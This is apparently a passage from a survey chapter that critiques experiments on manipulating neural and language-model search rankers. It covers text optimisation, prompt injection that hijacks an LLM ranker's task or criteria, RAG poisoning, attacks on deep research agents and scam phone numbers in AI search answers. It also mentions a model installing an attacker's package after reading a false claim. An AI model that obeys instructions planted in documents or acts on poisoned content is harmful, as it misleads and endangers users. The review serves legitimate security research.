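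The document counts in each row are better evidence, because the start was the best position for nearly two-thirds of the documents even though several positions were tried. To measure how much position matters, an experimenter would have to insert the same sentence at every boundary of the same documents and report all the results.

Ben-Tov and Sharif made a fairer comparison on an embedding retriever, using the same concepts for every position. GASLITE's optimised text reached the top ten for 55.2% of queries when placed before the attacker's message, 52.3% in the middle and 52.6% after it. These differences are negligible, since results varied by 16 to 18 percentage points across concepts and runs. However, GASLITE also optimised new text for each position, which could hide a real disadvantage. Position may also matter more for cross-encoders, the type that Bigdeli and colleagues attacked.

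### Control of text and control of tokens

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the ranker receives the list of tokens instead of the text itself. Some experiments let the attacker choose the tokens directly, but a real attacker can publish only text.

Controlling text gives an attacker less power than controlling tokens directly, because some lists of tokens cannot result from any text. Suppose a vocabulary contains the pieces "car", "carp", "pet" and "et", but not the whole word "carpet". An optimisation program finds that "car" followed by "pet" gives the best score, so the attacker publishes the word "carpet". BERT's tokeniser always takes the longest piece that fits, so the model receives "carp" and "et", two tokens that the attacker never tested.

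GASLITE avoids this problem by converting each draft to text and back during its search and discarding drafts whose tokens change. In a test on Harry Potter queries, leaving out this step reduced its average top-ten rate from 84.6% to 74.4%. CorpusPoisoning, an older gradient attack, has no such step. On the E5 retriever, it reached the top ten for 35.3% of known queries, while copying the query into the passage did so for 58.8%. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute CorpusPoisoning's weak results mainly to tokens that changed when its passages were converted to text and back.

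Tokenisers may also reserve tokens for their own use, for example as padding. If an attacker types the characters that represent such a token, a careful system treats them as ordinary text. An experiment that feeds the reserved token straight to the model therefore tests an attack that a web page could not carry out. GASLITE excludes reserved tokens, so its results do not depend on such attacks.

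### Repeated queries

Being allowed to query a system thousands of times is a capability, even though the results also add to the attacker's knowledge. Bigdeli and colleagues criticise AttChain, which tests its rewrites on the victim step by step, because real systems limit or charge for queries. They say that CRAFT needs access to the victim only during training.

CRAFT's published procedure doesn't quite match this description, because it still has the ranker score every candidate sentence at each possible position before keeping the best. With ten candidates and five positions, the ranker scores 50 versions of one document. The results against MiniLM, the primary victim, therefore reflect this feedback. The transfer results on other rankers, given earlier, are a better guide to what an attacker can achieve without querying the victim.

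Building the training data requires far more feedback. The method tries up to five rounds of revision, so with the same assumed numbers it could test 250 versions of each document, or 2.5 million for all 10,000 documents. The real total may be much smaller because the method stops early when a version reaches the top ten.

A query budget should specify how often the attacker may change a document as well as how often they may search. A researcher can send a draft to a reranker and get a result in a fraction of a second, but the owner of a web page has to publish the draft, wait for the search engine to index it and then search for it. If the engine visits the page once a day, testing 50 drafts takes 50 days. An attacker who can insert documents could instead publish all 50 drafts as separate pages and compare them with one search, if the engine does not remove near-duplicates.

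### When other publishers respond

Most attack experiments change one attacker's text and keep everything else fixed. On the web, other publishers also want to rank well and can react to what they see. Researchers call this setting *competitive search*. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) describes it as a game between publishers whose moves are the documents they write. In the contests that *CSP* (2025) simulates, every player edits a document, sees the new ranking and the rivals' texts, and then edits again.

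Competitors can undo most of an attack's gain by improving their own documents. In the five-document example from the first section, document E rose from rank 4 to rank 1 when its score reached 8.0. If the owners of B and C then raise their documents' scores to 8.5, E falls to rank 3, one place better than where it began. An experiment that stopped after the first edit would have shown a gain of three places.

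Competitors can respond to an attacker's changes without understanding the ranker. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes how less successful publishers tend to copy the features of top-ranked documents, which makes the documents in a collection more alike. Competitors could also copy a sentence the attacker adds, since anyone who opens the page can see it.

A success rate measured for one attacker can fall sharply when many attackers target the same query. On the TREC 2019 queries, CRAFT brought 79.5% of the Easy-5 documents into the top ten. If the owners of all fifty documents at positions 51 to 100 used CRAFT for the same query, at most ten could reach the top ten, a success rate of no more than 20%.

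*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) proves that when publishers care about several queries, their competition need not have an equilibrium, a state in which no publisher can do better by editing again. In an invented example, two shops compete for three queries, and each has 100 words to divide among them. The shop with more words on a query ranks first for it. Whatever one shop writes, the other can ignore the query on which its rival used the most words, put all 100 of its own words into the remaining two, and win both. The shops can't both win two of the three queries, so one of them always has a reason to edit.

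The same paper reports on ranking competitions in which students found it harder to improve a document's position for several queries at once with a neural ranker than with one based on hand-designed features. This is consistent with the evidence that neural rankers are easy to manipulate, because the students were writing for several queries and had no attack software. Automated competitors may do better. *RLRF* (2025) trains language models to raise their documents' rank and adapt to strategic opponents, whereas CRAFT learned from the ranker's feedback without facing a rival that responded.

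Attackers may also interfere with each other. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) considers several attackers who target the same questions, each promoting a different false answer. Even if all their documents reach the language model, at most one attacker can get the answer they want.

Much of the research on competitive search deals with honest edits. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* considers only changes that do not reduce a document's quality, so it is better evidence that collections change than it is of how quickly rivals would notice and counter a deliberate attack. Assuming a fixed collection is reasonable for a company's archive of old reports, whose writers have no interest in how the reports rank. It is much less plausible for a query like "car insurance", where the owners of the top results watch their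 positions and earn money from them.

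## Language models as rankers

A conventional ranker scores each document independently, so rival publishers who edit their pages can change the rank of an attacker's document but not its score. Many language-model rankers instead compare documents with each other, so a document's rank can depend on which documents it is compared with, the order in which the model receives them, and chance.

### Ranking by comparison

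Of the methods described in the first section, only the pointwise one has a scoring function $f(q,d)$. A pairwise ranker makes many separate choices, which a sorting procedure turns into a list, while a listwise ranker writes out the order itself. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng et al., 2025) also tests *setwise* rankers, which repeatedly pick the best document from a small set.

These choices need not be consistent. Suppose the attacker owns document C. Before the attack, the ranker prefers A to B and both to C, so C comes last. The attacker's edit reverses one preference, so C now beats A but still loses to B. The preferences now form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

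Suppose also that the system finds the best document in one pass, by comparing the first two documents and then comparing the winner with the third. The table shows the result for all six input orders.

| Input order | First comparison | Second comparison | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | A beats B | C beats A | C |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | C beats A | B beats C | B |
| B, C, A or C, B, A | B beats C | A beats B | A |

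If the system shuffles its input, C ranks first a third of the time. But most systems keep the order of the first search, so C always ranks first if it was last in that order and never does otherwise. A system that compares every pair and counts wins gives each document one win, so its tie-breaking rule decides which document ranks first.

Removing one document can also change the order of two others, which could not happen if each document had a fixed score. With the input order B, C, A, document A finishes first. If B drops out of the candidate set, C finishes first instead.

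The objective therefore has to be a probability. With $\pi$ for the input order and $\omega$ for everything else that varies between runs, such as random sampling of the model's output, the attacker wants a high value of:

$$\Pr_{\pi,\omega}\big[\mathrm{Rank}_{\pi,\omega}(q,d^{adv})\le k\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Rank}_{\pi,\omega}$ is the document's position in the output of one run, counted from one. The orders should follow the distribution the real system produces, which may be a single fixed order. An experimenter measures the attack's effect by subtracting the same probability for the unedited document. If C beats A in only 80% of runs, for example, C's chance of first place under shuffling falls from 33% to 27%, compared with zero before the edit.

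Like average boost, an average position over many runs hides how the results are spread. A document that comes first in 70% of runs and ninth in 30% has an average position of 3.4, and so does one that comes third in 60% and fourth in 40%.

### Sliding windows

A prompt can hold only a limited number of documents, so listwise rankers usually process a long list in overlapping windows. Bigdeli and colleagues ran RankZephyr, an open listwise reranker built on Mistral-7B, with windows of 20 documents and a step of 10.

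On a list of 1,000 documents, the ranker starts with a window at the bottom and reorders positions 981 to 1,000. It then moves the window up ten places and reorders positions 971 to 990, which now include the top ten documents from the previous window. It continues until it has reordered positions 1 to 20. A document that finishes in the lower half of any window keeps that position for the rest of the pass. A document can therefore rise from the bottom of the list to the top in one pass, but it can't fall more than 19 places.

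To reach the top ten, a document from the bottom has to finish in the upper half in each of the 99 windows. The table shows the probability of this, assuming that the document's chance is the same in every window and that the windows are independent.

| Starting position | Windows | Top ten, at 95% per window (%) | Top ten, at 99% per window (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6 | 73.5 | 94.1 |
| 75 | 8 | 66.3 | 92.3 |
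| 95 | 10 | 59.9 | 90.4 |
| 998 | 99 | 0.6 | 37.0 |

In practice, the chances of success in each window are neither equal nor independent. The document faces stronger competitors as it climbs, so the last few windows are the hardest. Still, a small risk of failure per window can ruin the attack for a Hard-5 document, though it hardly matters for an Easy-5 one. Many systems also pass only the top 100 candidates to the language model, so a document at position 998 would never enter a window.

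### What the RankZephyr result shows

CRAFT brought 44.5% of the Easy-5 documents into the top ten of MiniLM, its primary victim, but only 19.0% into the top ten of RankZephyr. On the Hard-5 documents, the rate fell from 22.2% to 5.6%. The rate also fell on the TREC 2019 queries, from 79.5% to 41.1% for the easy targets and from 56.9% to 23.5% for the hard ones.

The other attacks also became less effective, but by very different amounts. The next table covers the Easy-5 documents on MS MARCO and leaves out PRADA and PAT, which rarely reached the top ten of either ranker.

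| Attack | MiniLM, top 10 (%) | RankZephyr, top 10 (%) | RankZephyr rate as share of MiniLM rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9 | 0.6 | 5 |
| IDEM | 32.1 | 9.6 | 30 |
| EMPRA | 43.5 | 13.5 | 31 |
| CRAFT | 44.5 | 19.0 | 43 |
| AttChain | 34.5 | 15.9 | 46 |

Brittle-BERT's trigger words are nearly useless here. The attacks that add fluent text keep between 30% and 46% of their effect.

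Bigdeli and colleagues take the smaller gains as a sign that language-model rerankers are more robust, but the experiment can't establish that. They trained CRAFT on MiniLM's feedback and drew the targets from MiniLM's ranking, which gives any ranker that differs from MiniLM an advantage. CRAFT also did much worse on the embedding retriever Qwen3-Embedding, which scores each document without comparing it to others. On the hard MS MARCO targets, CRAFT's top-ten rate was even lower on Qwen3-Embedding than on RankZephyr. Testing robustness would require training the same attack on RankZephyr's feedback and measuring how far the documents rise.

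The result shows that an attacker who practises on a public cross-encoder loses more than half of the top-ten promotions when the real ranker is RankZephyr. For an attacker who can query RankZephyr, 19.0% is a lower limit, since that attacker could submit the same documents or find better ones. All these attacks try to make a document look relevant, but a language model can also fail in another way.

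### Instructions as vectors

A language-model ranker receives its task as text, in the same prompt as the documents. An attacker can therefore add a passage containing instructions for the model. This passage is a vector in the sense defined earlier. It changes the ranker's task without giving any signal of relevance, and the ranker's estimate of relevance may stay the same.

Qian and colleagues study two versions. *Decision objective hijacking* replaces the ranking task with a different task whose answer is the attacker's document. *Decision criteria hijacking* keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that the attacker's document counts as the most relevant. They class the first as grey-box, because the attacker's text has to suit the ranker's output format, and the second as black-box.

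Neither version needs gradients, scores or trial queries. The added text doesn't mention the user's query, so the attacker can put the same passage in any document. The attacker only has to guess that a language model does the ranking. Because an instruction gives the searcher no information, it can't justify a higher rank, whereas CRAFT's sentences might.

The formal condition for success has the order of the documents built in. The attacker's document has to satisfy this for every other document $d'$:

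$$f(q,d^{adv},d')>f(q,d',d^{adv})$$

If $f$ is the probability that the ranker picks whichever document comes first in the prompt, the condition means that the attacker's document wins more than half the time when both orders are equally likely. The experiments are less demanding, because each covers only one pair or one set of four passages. The table gives success rates on the TREC 2019 queries, each from up to 4,096 trials, where success means winning the pair or ranking first in the list.

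| Ranker | Pair, new task (%) | Pair, new criterion (%) | List of four, new criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8 | 3.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 26.8 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4 | 95.1 | 97.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.6 | 71.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The listwise rate for the two smallest models is close to the 25% expected from randomly shuffling four passages, while the attack works nearly every time on the larger models. Qian and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better.

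Qian and colleagues' own test on web pages gave the opposite result. For each of ten search queries, they added an instruction to the page that the model had ranked last of ten. Averaged over eleven ranking prompts, the page rose about 3.5 places with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 with the much larger Llama-3-70B. Ten queries is a small sample, but these gains are far smaller than the success rates on short passages suggest. They acknowledge that academic benchmarks may not reflect commercial systems.

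### An independent repetition

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments. Their pairwise and setwise success rates differed from the originals by less than 6 points on average. They also found that an error in the original text of the new-task attack on lists had caused invalid answers, and they corrected it with the original researchers.

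Even the corrected text often caused the ranker to give invalid answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave valid answers in only 2,919 of 4,096 trials. It put the attacker's document first in 1,595 trials, which is 54.6% of the valid answers but 38.9% of all trials. If a system keeps its old order whenever the model's answer is invalid, the lower figure is the better estimate of the attacker's chance of success.

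Larger models were generally more vulnerable in the repetition too, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the new criterion in 75.3% of pairs, compared with 3.3% for the next size up. Qwen3-32B followed the new criterion in 95.4% of pairs when the instruction was at the end of the passage and 57.9% when it was at the start. CRAFT's sentences usually worked best at the start, so an attacker who can only append a review or comment may do better with an instruction than with a relevance sentence.

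Yin and colleagues then added an instruction to the end of every passage that assessors had marked irrelevant, and reranked all of BM25's top 100 passages with a setwise ranker. The table shows nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ranker | No attack | New task | New criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.232 |
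| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.152 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.098 |

Under attack, the two strongest rankers do much worse than no reranking at all. Gemma-3-1B does no worse than before, but it was already useless as a ranker. Flan-T5-XL ranks nearly as well as Qwen3-8B and hardly reacts to the instructions. Yin and colleagues attribute this to its encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another writes the answer. The Flan-T5 models were also trained differently from the others, so the design may not be the reason.

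These losses measure damage to the results in an extreme case with dozens of attackers at once, not how likely one page owner is to succeed.

### Optimised product descriptions

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, attack listwise rankers with text meant to read like part of a product description. Their method, Rank Anything First (RAF), builds the text one token at a time. For each token, it uses gradients to shortlist candidates, then runs the model on each candidate to measure how well it promotes the product and how naturally it reads. The ranking goal is to make the model's answer begin with the product's name, so the method uses no relevance score.

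RAF needs white-box access to an open model. Xing and colleagues tested it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using lists of books, cameras and coffee machines. They shuffled each list and repeated every trial with ten random seeds, which comes closer to the probability defined above than a single fixed order would. But they report only average positions. With 30 added tokens, the averages ranged from 2.36 to 5.33, depending on the model and product type. They give the expected position without an attack as 5.5, the middle of a list of ten.

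Xing and colleagues did not measure that baseline, and it may be slightly too low. When they optimised only for natural text, without the ranking goal, the average position was 5.81. In the transfer test, they optimised camera descriptions on Llama-3.1-8B and tried them on other models. The average position was 3.37 on Llama, between 3.32 and 3.92 on the other three open models, and 5.76 on GPT-5.1. They describe the GPT-5.1 result as partial effectiveness, though they don't claim that RAF reliably compromises closed models. But 5.76 is about the same as the 5.81 they got without the ranking goal, so the result is no evidence that the attack works on GPT-5.1.

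RAF sometimes produces fluent text that has no effect on the rank. It can also converge on the same stock phrases for different products, which a duplicate-phrase filter could catch. One published text credits a book with a Pulitzer Prize. RAF doesn't check such claims, and a real Pulitzer would be a fair reason to recommend the book, so the attack may work partly because the ranker treats sellers' claims as true.

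### When the document must first be retrieved

In the RAF experiments, the attacker's document is already in the prompt. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attack in a complete shopping system. A retriever finds ten products, Qwen3-8B reorders them as a list, and the same model recommends three of the top five. The targets discussed here ranked tenth before the attack.

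With the ten candidates held fixed, an instruction that redefined relevance moved the target document to an average position of about 3.8. When the researchers indexed the edited text and searched again, the document stayed among the ten candidates in only 50.5% of cases with BM25 and 68.0% with an embedding retriever. The instruction helps the document when the language model ranks the candidates, but it also makes the text a worse match for the query, so the document is less likely to be retrieved.

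With BM25, the average position in the full system was 10.94, slightly worse than with no attack. That average probably combines two different outcomes. If the surviving documents rose to about fourth place, as they did with fixed candidates, the others must have fallen to around eighteenth. An attacker who needs a place in the top five might accept that risk despite the worse average.

RAF did much worse, moving the target only from tenth place to about 9.3 with fixed candidates, even with gradients from Qwen3-8B itself. In the full system, Yin and colleagues report success rates below 2% for all three gradient-based attacks. The products were real Amazon listings, and the ranker had already placed the targets last, which may explain why the results are so much weaker than those of Xing and colleagues.

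Documents altered by two versions of CORE stayed among the candidates most often, between 89.5% and 98.5% of the time. In these versions, another language model revises the added text after seeing the system's output. A small classifier trained on examples of these attacks detected them with an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 97.3%. An attacker who can test drafts against that classifier might evade it more often.

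These tests appeared in 2026, but they used rankers from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer models is the package experiment by Louck and colleagues. In it, the same false claim never led GPT-5.5 to install the attacker's package but often led Claude Opus 5 to do so. Because two models from the same year differed this much, success rates from Qwen3 or GPT-4.1-mini are a weak basis for predicting how a current ranker would behave.

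## Checking a threat model against its experiment

A published success rate applies to the attacker in the threat model only if the experiment gave its attacker no extra help. Readers can check this from the paper alone:

1. List what the threat model lets the attacker read, write and query.
2. Go through the published procedure and note every input and every call to a model.
3. Ask whether the stated attacker could get each of these, at that moment and that often.
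4. Note what the experimenters kept fixed that would change in a real system.

*Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues, is a good paper to check this way because it states its threat model in detail and gives pseudocode for its attack, CRAFT.

### Does CRAFT need the victim after training?

CRAFT's threat model describes the trained language model as "requiring no further access to the target system", which means the attack needs the victim only during training. The published procedure doesn't quite match this claim.

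Besides scoring every candidate sentence at each position, the pseudocode uses a ranker to find the top documents for the query, which the language model needs as context, and to look up the target's starting rank. With $S$ sentences for each of $P$ positions, the number of calls per document is:

$$2+S\times P$$

The table uses invented values for $S$ and $P$. The MS MARCO test set has 2,000 target documents, ten for each of 200 queries.

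| Sentences per position | Positions | Calls per document | Calls for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 22 | 44,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 52 | 104,000 |
| 20 | 8 | 162 | 324,000 |

An attacker could save a few calls by storing one ranked list per query, which supplies both the context and the starting ranks. Each trial version still needs its own call.

Three readings would remove the conflict, but each has a problem. The first is that the ranker in the pseudocode is the attacker's own copy of a public model. This fits the transfer tests, in which MiniLM guided the attack and other rankers were the victims, but not the main results, where MiniLM was both guide and victim. It also contradicts the paper's statement that CRAFT needs no surrogate model at this stage.

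Bigdeli and colleagues probably meant only that the language model writes the sentences without calling the victim, which is true. But the model needs the top-ranked documents as input, and someone has to choose among its sentences afterwards, so the claim is not true of the complete attack.

Or the experiments may have skipped the selection step and inserted one sentence at a fixed place, in which case the pseudocode does not describe the attack that produced the results. The code is public, so anyone could check which happened by running it and logging the calls.

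CRAFT is still a rank-only attack on any of these readings, because it uses only the order of the results and the threat model grants query access. The readings differ in how much query access CRAFT needs. A fair comparison with AttChain would allow both attacks the same number of calls.

Picking the best of many trial versions can raise the success rate a lot. If each of 50 versions had an independent 1.2% chance of reaching the top ten, at least one would get there 45% of the time, close to CRAFT's 44.5% on the Easy-5 documents. Real versions of one document tend to succeed or fail together, so a single CRAFT sentence surely has a better chance than 1.2%. But without a result for one unselected sentence, nobody can tell how much of the 44.5% comes from the trained model and how much from trying many versions.

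The EMPRA paper by Bigdeli and colleagues avoids this ambiguity, because its pseudocode lists the generic ranker as a separate input and the text rules out using the victim as that ranker.

### Candidates that never change

CRAFT's results cover only reranking, because BM25 picks the 1,000 candidates before the edit. In the threat model, however, the attacker edits the page before the search system indexes it. EMPRA's experiments also fix the candidates in advance.

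In a real system, the edit would also change the document's BM25 score, for better or worse. For each query word, BM25 multiplies a weight for the word's rarity by a factor that depends on how often the word occurs in the document ($tf$) and on the document's length compared with the average:

$$\frac{tf\,(k_1+1)}{tf+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

With the common settings $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, the factor is 1.00 for a passage of average length, 60 words, that contains a query word once. Adding a 20-word sentence without the query word lowers the factor to 0.94 because the passage is longer. If the added sentence contains the word once, the factor rises to 1.26.

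The rule of indirect relevance encourages sentences that avoid the query's wording, and such a sentence can therefore push a document out of the candidate set. CRAFT's published sentences often repeat query words, so most of its documents would probably have stayed in the set. Keeping the set fixed may not have inflated CRAFT's results much.

The 1,000 candidates are about 0.01% of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, so an attacker's page may well start outside the set. To test whether an edit gets the page into the set, an experimenter would have to index the edited text and search again, as Yin and colleagues did in their shopping system.

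### A coherence test that counts words

One of Bigdeli and colleagues' conditions on the training data requires each altered document to be linguistically coherent, with $\psi$ for a coherence function and $\tau$ for a threshold:

$$\psi(d^{adv})>\tau$$

The implementation is the vocabulary check described earlier, which requires at least five query-related terms. The formula scores the whole document, but the implementation tests only the sentence and not whether it fits the surrounding text.

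EMPRA uses the same word in a sense closer to its ordinary meaning, for a BERT model's estimate of whether one piece of text plausibly follows another. The paper's text compares the new sentence with its surroundings, but its pseudocode compares the altered document with the query, which would reward relevance a second time. This is probably a mistake in the pseudocode.

CRAFT applies the coherence condition only when building its training data. Its pseudocode for new documents contains no coherence check, so coherence there depends on what the language model learned in training.

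### Did the training filter make the test harder?

CRAFT was less successful on MS MARCO than on TREC. The earlier explanation, that 125 of the 200 MS MARCO test queries had failed the training filter, is an inference, because the paper doesn't report results for those 125 queries separately from the other 75.

The results of the other attacks support the inference. On the Easy-5 documents, EMPRA's top-ten rate is 43.5% on MS MARCO and 78.7% on TREC 2019. The corresponding rates are 12.9% and 42.1% for Brittle-BERT, 32.1% and 63.9% for IDEM, and 34.5% and 64.8% for AttChain. The earlier EMPRA experiments used 1,000 MS MARCO queries without such a filter, and EMPRA moved 74.3% of the easy documents into MiniLM's top ten even with its weakest generic ranker.

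For the hard targets, though, the filter probably isn't the whole explanation. CRAFT brought 222 of the 1,000 Hard-5 documents into the top ten. If all 222 belonged to the 75 queries that had passed the filter, which account for 375 documents, CRAFT's success rate on those queries would be 59.2%. In the original pool, 87.5% of the queries passed, so the rate for that pool would be 51.8%, still below the 56.9% and 53.8% on the two TREC sets. The shortfall is small enough to be sampling error, but it remains even under the assumption that lets the filter explain as much as possible. On the easy targets, the same calculation gives up to 88.9%, so the filter could fully explain the result there.

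When Bigdeli and colleagues built the training data, none of the hard documents for the 125 failed queries reached the top fifty. In the final test, CRAFT brought 705 hard documents into the top fifty, and at most 375 of them can belong to the other queries. At least 330 of the 625 documents for the failed queries (53%) therefore reached the top fifty. Many had evidently failed earlier because the first attack was weaker, not because the ranker was hard to manipulate. The filter probably lowered the MS MARCO results by an unknown amount, and the TREC queries were probably easier as well.

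### Six attacks side by side

Comparing attacks from different papers requires checking each one in the same way. The table covers five attacks described earlier and a sixth, WARP. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes WARP. A deep research agent runs many web searches for a question and writes a report with citations. WARP's attacker changes about 13 words on a forum or question-and-answer page that these agents already retrieve often.

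| Attack | Objective | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of queries | Write access | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | One document in the top ten for one query | Rank order | Exact query | Added text in one existing document | Many in training, and more per document as published |
| EMPRA | Better rank for one document | None, if a generic ranker guides it | Exact query | Added text in one existing document | None, or one to find the top result |
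| PoisonedRAG | A chosen false answer | The retriever's parameters, or none | Exact question | Several new passages | None |
| GASLITE | A place in the top ten for one or many queries | The retriever's parameters | Exact query or a sample | New passages, up to a fixed number | None |
| MIRAGE | A false answer to unseen questions | None | The fact in question | One new document | None |
| WARP | Retrieval and citation of the edited page | None | Not the exact queries | A few words on a popular page | None stated |

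The last entry for WARP is somewhat doubtful, because an attacker has to find out which pages agents retrieve often, and the obvious way to do that is to run searches.

PoisonedRAG shows why one label per attack is not enough. Tran and colleagues list it among white-box attacks because one version uses gradients to write text that the retriever will select, but another version requires no access to the retriever. Xu and colleagues instead classify the attack by its target, a set of questions fixed and known in advance, a description that fits both versions. Hiding the retriever's parameters would stop only the version that uses gradients.

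None of the six attacks has the lowest requirements in every column. GASLITE's attacker needs a copy of the retriever but no permission to change existing pages, while WARP's attacker needs no copy but must be able to edit a page that agents already use. Which is more realistic depends on the system under attack. For example, WARP's requirement is easy to meet on an open forum, where anyone can add to a page by posting a comment.

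### Capability levels for research agents

Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks, defences and risks in AI search and research systems and sorted them into levels by what the attacker can do. A study can appear at more than one level.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing (the system fails by itself, for example by inventing references) | 1 |
| C1 | Publish their own pages | 23 |
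| C2 | Edit existing pages that belong to others, such as forum threads | 3 |
| C3 | Place entries directly in the search results | 2 |
| C4 | Submit requests to the agent | 5 |
| C5 | Watch the agent's queries or network traffic | 2 |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as the search service | 0 |

The levels are better read as different kinds of access, although the survey ranks them from weakest to strongest. An attacker at C5 can only watch, which is much less useful for promoting a page than editing a popular thread at C2.

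Luo and colleagues argue that success rates from different papers are not comparable unless each paper states both the attacker's knowledge and the capability level. Two results from the survey show why. SafeSearch put an unreliable website straight into the search results, and the attack succeeded in up to 90.5% of cases. WARP edited a page and had to rely on the page's existing rank. Agents retrieved that page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. SafeSearch's higher rate does not show that its attack is stronger, because its attacker started with a place in the results and the two tests count different events as success.

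An attacker's capability can also depend on timing. In Breadcrumbing, another attack in the survey, the attacker adds one entry to the results of *every* search the agent makes, and all the entries support each other. Suppose an agent runs 20 searches and reads ten results each time. A planted page that appears only once is one of 200 results, and later searches will probably contradict it. If the attacker plants an entry in every search, the agent reads 20 of them and sees the false claim again whenever it tries to check it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend counting entries per round of searching instead of in total.

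To compare attacks, a study must state the attacker's knowledge and capability, and the objective and the system must also match. The survey's own experiment meets these conditions. In 3,520 runs in an offline test environment, attackers with the same budget tried to make an agent recommend their product. Hidden instructions and optimised promotional text had almost no effect. A third method, *agenda seeding*, introduces a made-up criterion for comparing products, such as a durability index for headphones. It made the attacker's product the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. Because the budget and the system were the same, the difference reflects the methods. An offline test can't show whether a commercial search engine would return the attacker's pages.

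The wider literature has the same gap. Of the 34 studies, 19 used offline or simulated collections, four added controlled content to real search results, and 11 worked on the live web. None of the 34 carried out a complete poisoning attack on a commercial deep research product. WARP ran its attack on three open-source systems and only analysed which pages the OpenAI and Google products retrieve and cite. A good reason for this restraint is that a real attack would mislead real users.

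The survey's abstract claims more broadly that no study tested poisoning from start to finish on any commercial product. The narrower claim about research products is safer, because the survey also lists a study that changed the recommendations of AI search systems on the live web by planting instructions in web pages.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The best-known cases outside the laboratory are frauds that reportedly use simple methods. ABP Live's *Google’s AI Search Is Accidentally Helping Scammers* summarises reports that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results, gave people fraudsters' phone numbers when they searched for a company's customer support. Experts believe that scammers publish the numbers on many little-visited websites and that Google's system repeats them without fully checking them. The Indian Express' *Fake customer care numbers may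 appear in Google AI Overviews, warns report* gives a similar explanation but adds that nobody is yet sure how the numbers get into the Overviews.

*Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search have all directed consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers an FBI allegation that a man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

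The phone-number cases match some of the usual assumptions well. A scammer who impersonates an airline can guess almost exactly what the airline's customers will type, so it is realistic to assume exact or nearly exact knowledge of the query. Publishing new pages is level C1, the most common level in the research. The attacker has the joint objective from retrieval-augmented generation, which requires the system to find the page and then repeat its claim.

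Other assumptions fit this scam badly. Neither ABP Live nor the Indian Express mentions scammers who train an imitation ranker or optimise text against one. If the explanation about little-visited sites is right, the scammers may not need a place in the top ten of the ordinary results. The fake number also answers the query directly, so the rule of indirect relevance would exclude this attack. Approximate fidelity is not enough for the payload, because a number with one wrong digit is worthless to the scammer.

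Attackers can also use methods that ranking experiments usually leave out. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining poisoned SERP*, lists three ways malware and scam pages reach visible places in search results: manipulated rankings, hacked websites and fraudulent advertisements. Hacking a site lets an attacker edit someone else's page, which the CRAFT threat model rules out. An attacker who buys an advertisement gets a visible place without having to manipulate the ranking.

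Company statements confirm that the problem exists but give little indication of its size. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in search, and cites Cornell Tech research on why enforcement at the source is difficult. ABP Live reports that Google told Wired its systems are "highly effective" at blocking scams, but its account gives no detection rate or number of cases.

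Luo and colleagues cite two measurement studies. A large 2026 survey of real web pages found instructions aimed at AI systems, most of them invisible to human readers. A 2025 study of political questions in Japan and the United States found that AI search often cited sources where outsiders can easily insert content. These studies show attempted attacks and opportunities for them, but not how often an attack changed an answer.

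The public evidence is limited. Several of the news articles draw on the same few reports, so they are not independent. A language model can also produce a wrong phone number by mistake, so a false answer doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the search. Crude attacks are the easiest to notice, while a page with one fluent extra sentence would look like any other page, so the lack of documented CRAFT-style attacks is only weak evidence that nobody uses them. Search companies could learn much more from their own records, which should show which pages a system retrieved for a false answer and when those pages last changed.
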